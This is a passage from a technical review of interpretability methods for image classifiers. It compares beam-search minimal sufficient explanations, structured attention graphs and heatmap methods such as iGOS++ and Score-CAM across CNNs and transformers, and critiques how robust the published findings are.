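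They also object that an MSE is minimal in grid patches but not in pixels. Removing any whole patch makes it insufficient, but part of a patch may be unnecessary. In the comparison with MultEX, the regions from beam search covered about 14% of the image on average and those from MultEX about 8%. Some of the difference may come from the confidence rule, since MultEX's regions grow a little when it has to meet a threshold.

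A coarse grid saves time and reduces the risk of masks that work like adversarial attacks. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) keeps the 90% rule and the beam search but replaces the squares with superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Their edges tend to follow the edges of objects, so a superpixel is less likely than a square to include parts of both the dog and the lawn.

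### From a list of sets to a graph

Even a complete list of MSEs doesn't show how confidence falls when part of an MSE is missing, and that pattern is what distinguishes AND from a plain average. Shitole and colleagues add this information in a structured attention graph (SAG).

The program first chooses three MSEs that overlap as little as possible, since dozens of near-duplicates would overwhelm a reader. It adds them one at a time, each time taking the MSE whose largest overlap with those already chosen is smallest. The chosen MSEs form the top of the graph. Below each one, the graph shows every set that results from deleting one patch, with the network's confidence for that set. The program repeats this for every set with at least 40% confidence.

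The worked search produced only two MSEs, and their graph would contain the following.

| Set | Confidence | Sets with one patch fewer |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.92 | A (0.50), C (0.35) |
| ABD | 0.93 | AB (0.70), AD (0.55), BD (0.45) |
| AB | 0.70 | A (0.50), B (0.40) |
| AD | 0.55 | A (0.50), D (0.10) |
| BD | 0.45 | B (0.40), D (0.10) |

Patch A appears under several sets, so the result is a graph, not a tree. The sets below an MSE, called its sub-explanations, show that the importance of a patch depends on which other patches are visible. Adding D to AB raises the confidence by 0.23, while adding D to A alone raises it by only 0.05. The contrast would be sharper if the graph included CD, because adding D to C raises the confidence by 0.60. A heatmap has to reduce these different effects to one score for D, and in the example it ranks D last.

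The graph can help diagnose mistakes, such as when VGGNet classified a photograph of a seashore as "shopping cart" because a fence on the coast looked like one. The network's confidence in that label was 52% with only the fence visible and more than 83% with the fence and its reflection, although the reflection was not sufficient by itself. A heatmap could have marked both regions, but not shown that the reflection was useful only as additional evidence.

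### Predicting the network's response

To test whether the graphs help people, Shitole and colleagues split 60 engineering students into three groups and gave one group SAGs, one I-GOS heatmaps and one Grad-CAM heatmaps. For each of ten ImageNet photographs, the students saw two copies with different parts hidden and predicted which copy would give the network more confidence in its original class. They answered first without an explanation and then with one. Neither copy matched any set of patches in the graph, so the students couldn't look up the answer.

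| Explanation | Correct answers out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SAG | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| I-GOS | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Guessing would give 5 correct answers on average, so the students with heatmaps did hardly better than chance. The difference between SAGs and each kind of heatmap was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Students with SAGs had averaged 57% before they saw the graphs, and according to the group's later summary, both kinds of heatmap slightly lowered scores. Students who used SAGs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those who used heatmaps were about equally confident in both cases.

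The task favored SAGs because its questions were about the effect of hiding patches, which a SAG shows directly and a heatmap only implies. According to the group's later summary, the study focused on images with multiple explanations, where a single heatmap is at its greatest disadvantage. The benefit of SAGs could be smaller for the many images with only one MSE. The study also used only ten photographs and students from one university, which is a narrow basis for claims about users in general.

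Part of the improvement came from the interface. A student with a SAG could click on one of the two copies to highlight the sets in the graph that shared patches with it. In a follow-up with 40 new students, one group had the graph without the highlighting, and another had the highlighting but only the MSEs at the top of the graph. Both groups scored significantly lower than the students with the full version. The group without the highlighting still did significantly better than the students with Grad-CAM or I-GOS, so the interface can't account for the whole difference.

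Students spent about 70% more time on a question with a SAG than with a heatmap. An earlier version of the graphs without the highlighting took even longer, and its users answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 86% for the final version.

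## Transformers and convolutional networks compared by heatmap and by search

A structured attention graph describes how one network responds to one photograph. Jiang and colleagues ran the same search on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and used the totals to compare families of networks. Their CVPR 2024 paper also compares the networks using two heatmap methods, so readers can check which conclusions about transformers and CNNs hold when the method changes.

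### Counting sub-explanations

The study covers 13 published networks and six variants of them. VGG19 and ResNet50 are the older CNNs. The newer CNNs are ResNet50s trained with more data augmentation, meaning more varied alterations of the training images. ConvNeXt is a CNN redesigned to resemble a transformer. Swin-T, Nest-T, DeiT-S and PiT-S are transformers. The other three are distilled transformers, which learned partly by imitating a CNN. All the published networks except VGG19 have between 19 and 28 million parameters, so size is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

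For each photograph, beam search first finds MSEs against a blurred baseline. The program then deletes patches from each MSE, one at a time, and counts the sub-explanations $n$ that keep at least a share $\tau$ of the network's confidence in the whole image:

$$f_c(n)\ge \tau f_c(x),\qquad \tau=0.8,\;0.7,\;0.6\text{ or }0.5$$

Suppose a network needs eight patches to reach 92% of its full confidence, and each patch adds 11.5 percentage points. Seven patches then give 80.5%, six give 69%, five give 57.5% and four give 46%. There are 8 ways to choose seven of the patches, 28 ways to choose six and 56 ways to choose five, so 92 sub-explanations reach at least 50%. A network that behaved like the AND function would lose all its confidence if any one patch were removed, so it would have no such sub-explanations.

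Jiang and colleagues call a network compositional if it adds up evidence from many parts, so that losing one part lowers its confidence only a little. They treat a large number of sub-explanations as a sign of this. They call a network disjunctive if, like the OR function, it has many small MSEs, each of which is enough alone.

| Network | Type | MSEs per image | Patches per MSE | Sub-explanations with at least 80% | With at least 50% |
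|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Older CNN | 6.76 | 7.28 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet50-A2 | Newer CNN | 9.10 | 5.99 | 53 | 214 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Redesigned CNN | 10.28 | 6.14 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.90 | 8.01 | 222 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 7.72 | 8.01 | 128 | 3,731 |
| DeiT-S-distilled | Distilled transformer | 10.55 | 5.72 | 60 | 432 |
| LeViT-256 | Distilled transformer | 12.59 | 5.50 | 55 | 254 |

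The figures for ResNet50-A2 and the two DeiT networks are averages over three training runs. They vary far less between runs than between families. At the 50% threshold, the standard deviation is 1,257 for DeiT-S and 65 for its distilled version, compared with a gap of about 3,300 between the two. Random variation in training therefore can't explain the main contrast. The chest X-ray ranking lacked this check.

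The paper's abstract describes traditional CNNs as more disjunctive than transformers. The term "disjunctive" fits the newer CNNs and the distilled transformers, which have many small MSEs. It fits the older CNNs poorly, because ResNet50 has fewer MSEs than Swin-T and its MSEs are only slightly smaller. ConvNeXt-T has many small MSEs and thousands of sub-explanations, so it counts as both disjunctive and compositional.

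Individual photographs also differ widely from these averages. The newer CNNs and distilled transformers can classify up to 20% of the images with as few as two patches, but the ordinary transformers can still do so for about 10%. Jiang and colleagues warn that any of the networks may use any of these strategies on a given image.

### The effect of a few large explanations

The number of sub-explanations depends on the size of an MSE as well as on how quickly confidence falls. If the additive network above combined evidence in the same way but needed twelve patches instead of eight, each adding 7.6 points, it would have 1,585 sub-explanations with at least 50% confidence instead of 92.

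A set of eight patches has 254 smaller, non-empty subsets. Swin-T averages 8.90 MSEs per image. If each had exactly eight patches, they would give at most about 2,260 sub-explanations per image. The reported average is 7,268, so some MSEs must be larger. A minority of photographs with very large MSEs may therefore dominate the published averages for the transformers and for ConvNeXt-T.

A large MSE is a sign that the network draws on many parts, so the contrast isn't an artefact. But the count depends on both how many patches a network needs and how gently its confidence declines when some are missing. Dividing the count by the number of possible subsets would separate the two.

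### Batch normalisation

Jiang and colleagues removed design features from ConvNeXt and Swin-T one at a time to find out what produces so many sub-explanations. They first shrank the area over which each network combines information in a single step, using filters 3 cells wide in ConvNeXt-T-3 and attention windows 4 cells wide in the first two stages of Swin-T-4. The number of sub-explanations at the 50% threshold fell by about 40% in both.

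They then changed how the networks normalise their activations, the internal values that one layer passes to the next. Networks normalise them to keep training stable, usually by

$$z_k=\frac{a_k-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of channel $k$. In batch normalisation, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that one channel over many training images, and they stay fixed once training is over. Layer normalisation computes them across all the channels for the image being classified, and group normalisation does so across groups of channels.

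| Network | Normalisation | Sub-explanations with at least 80% | With at least 50% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T-3 | Layer | 526 | 3,090 | 81.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T-3-GN | Group | 472 | 7,477 | 82.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T-3-BN | Batch | 64 | 673 | 80.8% |
| Swin-T-4 | Layer | 139 | 4,276 | 81.1% |
| Swin-T-4-GN | Group | 208 | 7,039 | 81.1% |
| Swin-T-4-BN | Batch | 43 | 943 | 80.6% |

Switching from layer to batch normalisation removed 78% of the sub-explanations at the 50% threshold in both networks. For ConvNeXt, the size of the MSEs can't easily explain this, because ConvNeXt-T-3 and its batch-normalised version both average 9.31 MSEs per image, with averages of 6.56 and 6.50 patches per MSE. The two could still differ in how many very large MSEs they have, but this is the cleanest comparison in the paper. The switch also changes the network itself, not just how researchers describe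 it.

The increase under group normalisation is less clear. ConvNeXt-T-3-GN's MSEs average 7.96 patches, more than the layer-normalised version's, and larger MSEs raise the count by themselves.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels dominate the prediction, so hiding the patch that activates one of them greatly weakens it. As evidence, they show that the strongest channels stand out much more from the rest in the batch-normalised networks.

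The formula suggests that layer normalisation may also partly make up for missing evidence, which would slow the fall in confidence. Suppose two channels have activations of 4 and 0, and hiding some patches halves them to 2 and 0. Layer normalisation gives 1 and −1 in both cases, because the mean and standard deviation halve too. Batch normalisation, with its mean and standard deviation both fixed at 2, gives 1 and −1 before the patches are hidden but 0 and −1 afterwards. The paper doesn't test this possibility.

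Normalisation doesn't fully explain the differences between families. DeiT-S-distilled uses layer normalisation, as DeiT-S does, but has about as many sub-explanations as the CNNs.

### iGOS++ and cross-testing

A count of sub-explanations doesn't show whether two networks use the same parts of a photograph. For that, Jiang and colleagues turned to heatmaps. Their main method was iGOS++, which looks for a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1. In simplified form, with $x'$ as a blurred copy of the image, it minimises

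$$f_c\big((1-M)x+Mx'\big)-f_c\big(Mx+(1-M)x'\big)+g(M)$$

The first term is the network's confidence after the marked region is blurred, and the second is its confidence when only the marked region is sharp. The penalty $g$ keeps the mask small and smooth. According to *iGOS++* (2020), earlier methods of this kind considered only the effect of removing evidence. The second term helps avoid masks that work like adversarial attacks.

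The method has helped find at least one real fault in a classifier. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the Oregon State group applied it to a CNN that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and some of its heatmaps marked a printed character in the corner. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps had marked only the chest area. The network still diagnosed COVID-19 when the chest was blurred and only the character was visible. After the group removed such characters from the data, its classifiers did much better on new images.

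Cross-testing means making a heatmap with one network and computing its insertion and deletion scores on another. If revealing Swin-T's top-ranked regions quickly restores DeiT-S's confidence, those regions contain evidence that DeiT-S can use. When one photograph of a cougar was partly hidden according to Swin-T's heatmap, confidence was 77% for Swin-T, 97% for DeiT-S-distilled and 85% for DeiT-S, but only 42% for a newer ResNet50, 22% for ConvNeXt-T and 16% for VGG19.

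Jiang and colleagues rescale each network's scores relative to its confidence in whole images, because raw scores would favour networks that are confident about everything. A score close to 1 means that the top-ranked regions restore nearly all of that confidence on average, and a score above 1 means that the network is more confident about partly hidden images than about whole ones. Two of the batch-normalised variants exceed 1.1 with their own heatmaps. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these variants need fewer patches, but unusually low confidence in whole images would also raise the scores.

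They then used kernel PCA, which can plot many-dimensional data in two dimensions, to place networks with similar insertion scores close together. The plot shows rough clusters of older CNNs, newer CNNs, ConvNeXts, ordinary transformers and distilled transformers.

The insertion scores aren't symmetrical. VGG19's heatmap gives ConvNeXt-T a score of 0.823, but ConvNeXt-T's heatmap gives VGG19 only 0.651. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older CNNs rely on fewer features, most of which newer networks also use. They add that averaging the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and a newer ResNet50 raised accuracy to 82.9%, from 82.1% for the best of the three. One would expect this gain if the three networks used different features, but combining networks often helps a little anyway.

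### Family resemblance and fit to one network

iGOS++ fits its mask to the network it explains, so that network's response to its own heatmap is an unfair standard. A better standard is the response of a second copy of the same design from another training run. Jiang and colleagues cross-tested three copies of Swin-T and report a mean insertion score of 0.869 (standard deviation 0.052).

Three copies of Swin-T make nine pairings of network and heatmap, three of which pair a network with its own heatmap. The mean and spread would result if those three scored about 0.94, as Swin-T does on its own heatmap, and the other six scored about 0.83. If so, one Swin-T scores hardly higher on another's heatmap than on VGG19's, where it scores 0.824.

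Deletion scores depend more on the network family than insertion scores do. By the same reasoning, removing the regions marked by another Swin-T gives a deletion score of about 0.18, which is better (lower) than the 0.245 for VGG19's heatmap. So the regions that help Swin-T when revealed are largely common to all the networks, while the regions that hurt it when removed are more specific to its design. The plotted clusters use insertion scores, which are less informative here.

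### The repeat with Score-CAM

As a check, Jiang and colleagues repeated the cross-testing on eight networks with Score-CAM, a method that doesn't use gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, start from the feature maps $A^k$, as Grad-CAM does, but they weight each one by an experiment on the image. They stretch the feature map to the size of the image, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and use the result $H^k$ as a mask:

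$$\alpha_k=f_c(x\circ H^k)-f_c(x_b),\qquad M=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel, and $x_b$ is a baseline image. A feature map gets a large weight if the part of the image it responds to is enough to produce confidence in the class.

Jiang and colleagues report similar trends in the repeat. The older CNNs are again close together, as are the transformers. ConvNeXt-T is closer to the transformers, and distillation moves DeiT-S towards the older CNNs. The exception is LeViT-256, which no longer resembles the other distilled transformer and becomes an outlier.

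The scores behind the plot are less reassuring. The table compares each network's insertion score for its own heatmap with its score for VGG19's.

| Network tested | iGOS++, own heatmap | iGOS++, VGG19's | Score-CAM, own heatmap | Score-CAM, VGG19's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| ResNet50 | 0.926 | 0.880 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.947 | 0.823 | 0.632 | 0.752 |
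| Swin-T | 0.943 | 0.824 | 0.679 | 0.706 |
| Nest-T | 0.932 | 0.812 | 0.656 | 0.721 |
| DeiT-S | 1.008 | 0.853 | 0.664 | 0.758 |
| DeiT-S-distilled | 0.995 | 0.852 | 0.726 | 0.815 |
| LeViT-256 | 0.974 | 0.879 | 0.781 | 0.844 |

With iGOS++, each of the 19 networks responds best to its own heatmap. With Score-CAM, the seven networks other than VGG19 respond better to VGG19's heatmap than to their own, and ConvNeXt-T scores lower with its own heatmap than with any of the other seven networks' heatmaps. Rescaling can't have caused this, because each comparison uses two heatmaps on the same network.

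If a network's own heatmap scores worse on that network than another network's heatmap does, it is a poor record of what the network uses. Score-CAM does somewhat better on the deletion scores. Four of the eight networks (VGG19, Nest-T, DeiT-S and DeiT-S-distilled) lose the most confidence when the regions removed are those marked by their own heatmap rather than another network's. For ConvNeXt-T, its own heatmap again scores worst of the eight.

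The way Score-CAM makes its masks may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues tested it mainly on VGG16, a close relative of VGG19. VGG networks set negative activations to zero before they reach the feature map, so the mask hides every place where the feature doesn't respond. Activations in transformers and in ConvNeXt can be negative. Rescaling values of −2, 0 and 2 gives 0, 0.5 and 1, so a place with no response stays half visible and the mask no longer isolates the feature.

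The weights are another possible cause. The published algorithm passes them through a softmax, which makes them all positive and makes them sum to 1. If the inputs are probabilities, as the paper recommends elsewhere, the largest weight can be at most $e$ (about 2.7) times the smallest. Every feature map then counts nearly the same, however the network responded to it. Some software may skip the softmax. The cross-testing doesn't test either explanation.

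### Whether Score-CAM is the weaker method

Jiang and colleagues attribute the differences to Score-CAM. Its heatmaps have insertion scores of roughly 0.63 to 0.78 when tested on the network that produced them, which they put at 20% to 30% below iGOS++. They also cite LeViT-256's deletion score on its own heatmaps, which is 0.433 with Score-CAM and 0.117 with iGOS++, and conclude that Score-CAM may be less reliable on that network.

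The comparison of insertion scores isn't neutral. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* states that iGOS++ optimises the insertion score, so a high score shows that the optimisation worked. An equally high score from a method that doesn't optimise it would be more surprising. The reply is still probably right, because the evidence against Score-CAM doesn't depend on iGOS++. Its heatmaps do worse than VGG19's even when only Score-CAM heatmaps are compared.

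But the argument about LeViT-256 applies almost equally to ConvNeXt-T, whose deletion score under Score-CAM is 0.412. If LeViT-256's position on the plot is unreliable for that reason, so is the finding that ConvNeXt-T lies near the transformers, and the Score-CAM results can't confirm the clusters either.

The two methods agree moderately. For each network tested, the heatmaps of the other seven can be ranked by insertion score under each method. In the published scores, the iGOS++ and Score-CAM rankings have an average correlation of 0.57, ranging from 0.25 for Swin-T to 0.82 for the two older CNNs. Much of this agreement comes from the heatmaps of ConvNeXt-T and Nest-T, which usually rank near the bottom with both methods, so it is weak evidence about differences between network families.

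Under Score-CAM, every network responds best to the heatmaps of VGG19 and ResNet50, so the transformers don't respond best to one another's. The asymmetry between old and new networks persists: ConvNeXt-T scores 0.752 with VGG19's heatmap, while VGG19 scores 0.517 with ConvNeXt-T's. But this asymmetry no longer supports its original interpretation, since ConvNeXt-T's heatmap may do badly on VGG19 either because ConvNeXt-T uses different features or because the heatmap is bad.

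The repeat couldn't check the remaining clusters. It included none of the newer ResNet50s and none of the variants with different normalisation.

Jiang and colleagues also ran the cross-testing on six networks using iGOS++ with a baseline of zeros instead of a blurred one, and again report similar trends. But in this version ConvNeXt-T scores 0.709 with VGG19's heatmap and 0.683 with its own, and DeiT-S does slightly better with its distilled version's heatmap than with its own. So whether each network responds best to its own heatmap depends on the baseline as well as the method.

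### Distillation under both procedures

One finding holds despite Score-CAM's weaknesses. If distillation makes a transformer more like the CNNs, replacing DeiT-S's heatmap with the distilled version's should raise insertion scores more for CNNs than for other networks. The table shows the changes in score.

| Network tested | iGOS++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | +0.090 | +0.026 |
| ResNet50 | +0.086 | +0.029 |
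| ConvNeXt-T | +0.041 | +0.009 |
| Swin-T | +0.047 | +0.009 |
| Nest-T | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| LeViT-256 | +0.056 | +0.023 |

The distilled heatmap is better for every network, which could just mean that it is a better heatmap. But the older CNNs gain the most from it with both methods. With iGOS++, PiT-S and its distilled version show the same pattern. Comparing the two versions of DeiT-S works better than the plot because it cancels errors that Score-CAM makes equally on both. However, the Score-CAM differences are small, and the paper gives no margin of error for them.

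The search supports the same conclusion. Distillation cut DeiT-S's sub-explanations at the 50% threshold from 3,731 to 432 and its average MSE from 8.01 patches to 5.72. That puts the distilled version close to ResNet50-A2, a newer CNN. Using a grey baseline reduces the gap between ordinary transformers and the other networks but doesn't eliminate it.

These results are consistent, but they concern different similarities between distilled transformers and CNNs, and neither implies the other. The heatmaps suggest that distilled transformers rely on image regions that CNNs can also use. The search shows that their confidence drops about as quickly as that of CNNs when part of the evidence is missing.

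### Where the evidence is and how it combines

Comparisons by search and by heatmap can give different results, as they do for the batch-normalised ConvNeXt. Its count of 673 sub-explanations is much closer to that of a CNN such as ResNet50 than to those of the other ConvNeXts, but in the cross-testing it groups with the ConvNeXts. VGG19 scores 0.660 with the batch-normalised ConvNeXt's heatmap and 0.651 with the layer-normalised version's, but 0.863 with ResNet50's.

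These results are compatible. AND and the plain average of two inputs use the same evidence, so a heatmap that marks both inputs would be correct for either. The two functions differ in how much output remains when one input is missing. Sub-explanation counting detects that difference, but cross-testing with a correct heatmap might not. Batch normalisation appears to have made ConvNeXt behave more like AND without much changing which regions it uses.

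The search therefore doesn't replicate the map of feature use, and it couldn't have refuted it either, because it doesn't measure the same thing as the heatmaps. To replicate the map by search, researchers could show one network's MSEs to another and record how often the second network keeps 90% of its own confidence. The published comparison does this only with heatmaps.

Heatmaps provide no evidence for the claim about compositionality, because the claim concerns confidence for combinations of patches and a heatmap gives only an importance score for each patch. The evidence comes from the counts, the repeated training runs and the change of normalisation.

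### Later searches on other networks

In 2025, Kelly and colleagues compared 15 networks with a search that doesn't use a fixed grid. Their tool, ReX, divides an image into four parts and tests which combinations preserve the top class. It then subdivides the successful parts, repeats this from 20 random starting divisions, and ranks the pixels by how much they contributed. Finally, it reveals pixels in that order over a baseline of zeros until the original class returns. The table gives the average share of the image revealed by that point, for a mix of 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

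| Architecture, three networks each | Share of the image needed |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5–8% |
| EVA, a very large transformer | 5–7% |
| ViT, an ordinary transformer | 10–16% |
| ResNet152 | 13–14% |
| Inception, an older CNN design | 23–25% |

ConvNeXt needs less of the image than older CNNs, as it did in the beam search, even though the search, the baseline and the test of sufficiency all differ. The finding that ordinary transformers need more patches than CNNs isn't replicated here. The amount of the image the ViTs need overlaps with the amount ResNet152 needs, and EVA needs much less than any of the older CNNs, so in this sample, whether a model is a transformer or a CNN predicts little about how much of the image it needs.

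The networks also differ in size, pretraining data and input resolution, any of which might matter more than architecture. Kelly and colleagues find that larger models tend to need fewer pixels and suggest that this may be a sign of overfitting. They also interpret a small set of pixels more favourably, as a sign that a network copes well with blanked-out images. All 15 networks needed more pixels for photographs they misclassified, but the gaps between architectures remain among correctly classified photographs.

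This result concerns only the size of explanations. ReX can find several sufficient sets in one image, but the comparison uses just the highest-ranked one and doesn't test how confidence falls when part of it is missing. Kelly and colleagues argue that minimal pixel sets would give the study of compositionality a firmer basis, but they measure only the sets' size, position and overlap.

*DD-CAM* (2026) uses another kind of search that works on both CNNs and transformers. It adapts delta debugging, which programmers use to reduce a failing test case to the part that causes the failure. DD-CAM looks for a minimal set of internal units that preserves the network's prediction, then turns that set into a heatmap. It tests units one at a time unless they interact in the final classification step, in which case it tests combinations. The paper reports more faithful heatmaps and better localisation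 than other Grad-CAM-type methods. This result compares methods, so it doesn't change the findings about normalisation or the clusters of networks.

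## How independent the search is of the heatmaps it checks

Beam search tests every set of patches it returns by running the network on it, which most heatmap methods don't do for the regions they highlight. But the search also uses a heatmap to rank the patches, a baseline to fill the hidden ones, and a coarse grid. If the heatmap being checked depends on the same choices, it can agree with the search results because both share an error.

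### The ranking that guides the search

The original search, described in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, takes both its starting patches and the 15 candidates for each extension from a heatmap. With a beam width of 5, it can reach a two-patch MSE only if one patch is among the heatmap's top 5 and the other among its top 16. Only 65 of the 1,176 possible pairs (5.5%) meet this condition. For sets of seven patches, the share is at most 0.12%. The sets it can reach are the ones worth trying if the heatmap is good, but a search that uses a bad heatmap will miss most of the MSEs.

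A bad heatmap can cause the search to miss an MSE, but not to accept an insufficient set, because the search runs the network on each set. So the claim that a region found by the search is sufficient doesn't depend on the heatmap. But claims that no other region is sufficient, that an image has only two MSEs, or that the smallest MSE has six patches do depend on it.

The heatmaps that guide the search may also affect comparisons between networks. Shitole and colleagues found fewer MSEs for ResNet-50 than for VGGNet, and they suspect the cause is the difference between the heatmaps that guided the two searches.

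The exhaustive search, limited to the heatmap's top ten patches, found more than one non-overlapping MSE in 11% of images, while beam search with a width of 15 did so in 18%. The exhaustive search misses almost nothing within those ten patches, so most of the difference probably comes from patches that the heatmap ranked lower.

It is less clear whether the search in the comparison of transformers and CNNs also started from heatmaps. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) say they follow Shitole and colleagues' search, with a beam width of 5, in *Examining the Difference Among Transformers and CNNs with Explanation Methods*, an earlier version of that study. They don't name a heatmap or describe another way to choose the starting patches. Most likely a heatmap of each network guided the search on that network, but confirming this would require checking the code.

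If that happened, a method that works badly on transformers could have distorted their results. A search with a bad ranking misses small MSEs and finds larger ones instead, which raise the count of sub-explanations and make the network look more compositional.

### What the search and the heatmaps both measure

Some heatmap methods have more in common with the search than others. The comparison below assumes that the search uses a blurred baseline.

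| Heatmap method | What it measures | What it shares with the search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Effect of a tiny change to the photograph | Only the network's output |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps weighted by gradients | A coarse grid |
| Integrated Gradients | Slopes between baseline and photograph | The baseline, if it is also blurred |
| Occlusion | Drop in output when one patch is hidden | Hiding patches behind a baseline |
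| iGOS++ | Confidence with the region hidden, and with only the region visible | The baseline, and half of what it optimises |

The search overlaps most with iGOS++, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right about the network. Agreement between the search and Grad-CAM is stronger evidence, unless the search started from the Grad-CAM map. Even if it didn't, the two may use the same grid, since Shitole and colleagues chose 7 by 7 patches to match Grad-CAM's resolution.

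### Grey in place of blur

Jiang and colleagues also repeated their search on one network from each of four families, with hidden pixels set to zero instead of blurred. They call this baseline grey, while Shitole and colleagues call it black. Both names can be right, because zero is black in an ordinary image file but medium grey once the average colour has been subtracted.

| Network | Baseline | MSEs per image | Patches per MSE | Sub-explanations with at least 80% | With at least 50% |
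|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Blur | 6.76 | 7.28 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet50 | Grey | 6.62 | 7.65 | 21 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Blur | 10.28 | 6.14 | 980 | 5,360 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Grey | 9.38 | 6.98 | 81 | 769 |
| Swin-T | Blur | 8.90 | 8.01 | 222 | 7,268 |
| Swin-T | Grey | 10.03 | 6.99 | 171 | 1,374 |
| LeViT-256 | Blur | 12.59 | 5.50 | 55 | 254 |
| LeViT-256 | Grey | 11.01 | 6.33 | 42 | 235 |

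With grey instead of blur, Swin-T has 81% fewer sub-explanations at the 50% threshold and ConvNeXt-T has 86% fewer, while ResNet50 has only 21% fewer. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T still have more than the other two networks at both thresholds, but Swin-T has only 6 times as many as ResNet50 with grey, compared with 24 times as many with blur.

The claim that transformers need more patches than CNNs does not hold across baselines. Swin-T's MSEs are larger than ResNet50's with the blur baseline but smaller with the grey one. The order of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T at the 80% threshold also reverses. With both baselines, LeViT-256 has the most MSEs and the smallest, and ResNet50 has the fewest.

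In one respect, the grey result is better evidence for compositionality than the blurred one. Swin-T's larger MSEs could explain part of its lead with blur, but with grey its MSEs are smaller than ResNet50's on average, and it still has about 137 sub-explanations per MSE, compared with 35 for ResNet50. As with blur, a few much larger MSEs must contribute to Swin-T's average.

The repeat with a grey baseline didn't include the networks with different normalisation, so the normalisation result has been shown only for blurred baselines. Switching ConvNeXt-T-3 from layer to batch normalisation removed 78% of its sub-explanations, which is less than ConvNeXt-T lost when only the baseline changed.

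### Two versions of the same comparison

The 2022 version of the study also used both baselines, so there are four sets of results for the same four network designs. These are the numbers of sub-explanations at the 50% threshold:

| Version and baseline | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | LeViT-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, grey | 374 | 434 | 602 | 205 |
| 2022, blur | 122 | 731 | 1,526 | 58 |
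| 2024, grey | 234 | 769 | 1,374 | 235 |
| 2024, blur | 297 | 5,360 | 7,268 | 254 |

The two grey rows should match if the procedure stayed the same, but they don't. ResNet50's MSEs per image also fell from 13.52 to 6.62. Changing the baseline from grey to blur cut ResNet50's sub-explanations by two thirds in 2022 but raised them by 27% in 2024. Something besides the baseline must have changed between the versions, perhaps the ranking of the patches or the rule for counting two MSEs as distinct.

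The conclusions also changed. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues described transformers with global attention, such as DeiT-S, as disjunctive, and CNNs as more compositional than disjunctive. In the 2024 version, they described transformers as compositional and traditional CNNs as more disjunctive. DeiT-S had 307 sub-explanations with grey in the first version and 3,731 with blur in the second. The first count was lower than ResNet50's in the same version.

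The effect of distillation on DeiT-S is also much less certain than it appears from the 2024 figures. In 2022, with a grey baseline, three training runs of each network gave an average of 299 sub-explanations for DeiT-S and 262 for the distilled version, with standard deviations of 66 and 32, so the difference could be chance. The search's evidence that distillation makes a transformer more like a CNN may therefore depend on the baseline or on whatever else changed between 2022 and 2024.

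The repeated training runs in both versions don't protect against an effect of the search settings, which are the same in every run.

Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T have more sub-explanations than ResNet50 and LeViT-256 in all four rows. This consistency makes it the best-supported result of the comparison, although ConvNeXt-T's lead over ResNet50 is only 16% in the first row.

### Photographs with holes in them

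A network's confidence can fall for two reasons when most of a photograph is hidden. Evidence is missing, and the picture no longer looks like anything in the training data. A simple way to write this is

$$f_c(N)=e(N)-h(N)$$

where $e(N)$ is the confidence that the visible patches would justify and $h(N)$ is the loss caused by the filling around them. The search observes only the difference.

Suppose seven patches justify 95% of the full confidence in two networks. The filling doesn't affect the first network, so the seven patches pass the 90% test. In the second, the filling lowers the figure to 85%, so the search has to add more patches. The result would make the second network seem to rely on more of the image, although both use the same evidence.

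Networks differ in how much accuracy they lose when parts of an image are removed. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Naseer and colleagues, who removed half of the image regions at random. DeiT-S kept an accuracy of 70%, while ResNet50's fell to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. It seems likely that the remaining regions often still contained evidence of the class, so the holes themselves probably caused much of ResNet50's drop.

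Jiang and colleagues use compositionality to explain why some networks cope well with hidden regions, but they also measure it by hiding regions, which makes the meaning of "compositional" less clear. A network that tolerates grey or blurred patches without being compositional would also keep more confidence when a patch of an MSE is hidden, and so have more sub-explanations. To separate this tolerance from compositionality, researchers could put the same filling over patches of sky or lawn that the network doesn't use and measure how much confidence it loses.

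The search can also select combinations of patches whose high confidence comes partly from the filling. With a width of 5, it tests up to 75 combinations per round and keeps the five with the highest confidence. Some may rank high because the outline of the visible area resembles part of the object. Shitole and colleagues reduce this risk by softening the edges of each patch, so that sharp corners don't act as features. Retesting each finished MSE with a filling the search didn't use would show whether the risk remains. If the MSE is still sufficient, its high confidence probably wasn't due to the first filling.

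### The position of the grid

On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 49 patches is 32 pixels wide. A detail 16 pixels wide can fall inside one patch or across the border between several. If its position is random, it falls inside one patch a quarter of the time, across two half of the time and across four a quarter of the time. On average it touches

$$\left(1+\tfrac{16}{32}\right)^2=2.25$$

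patches. The same detail can therefore add one patch to an MSE or four, depending on where the grid lines are.

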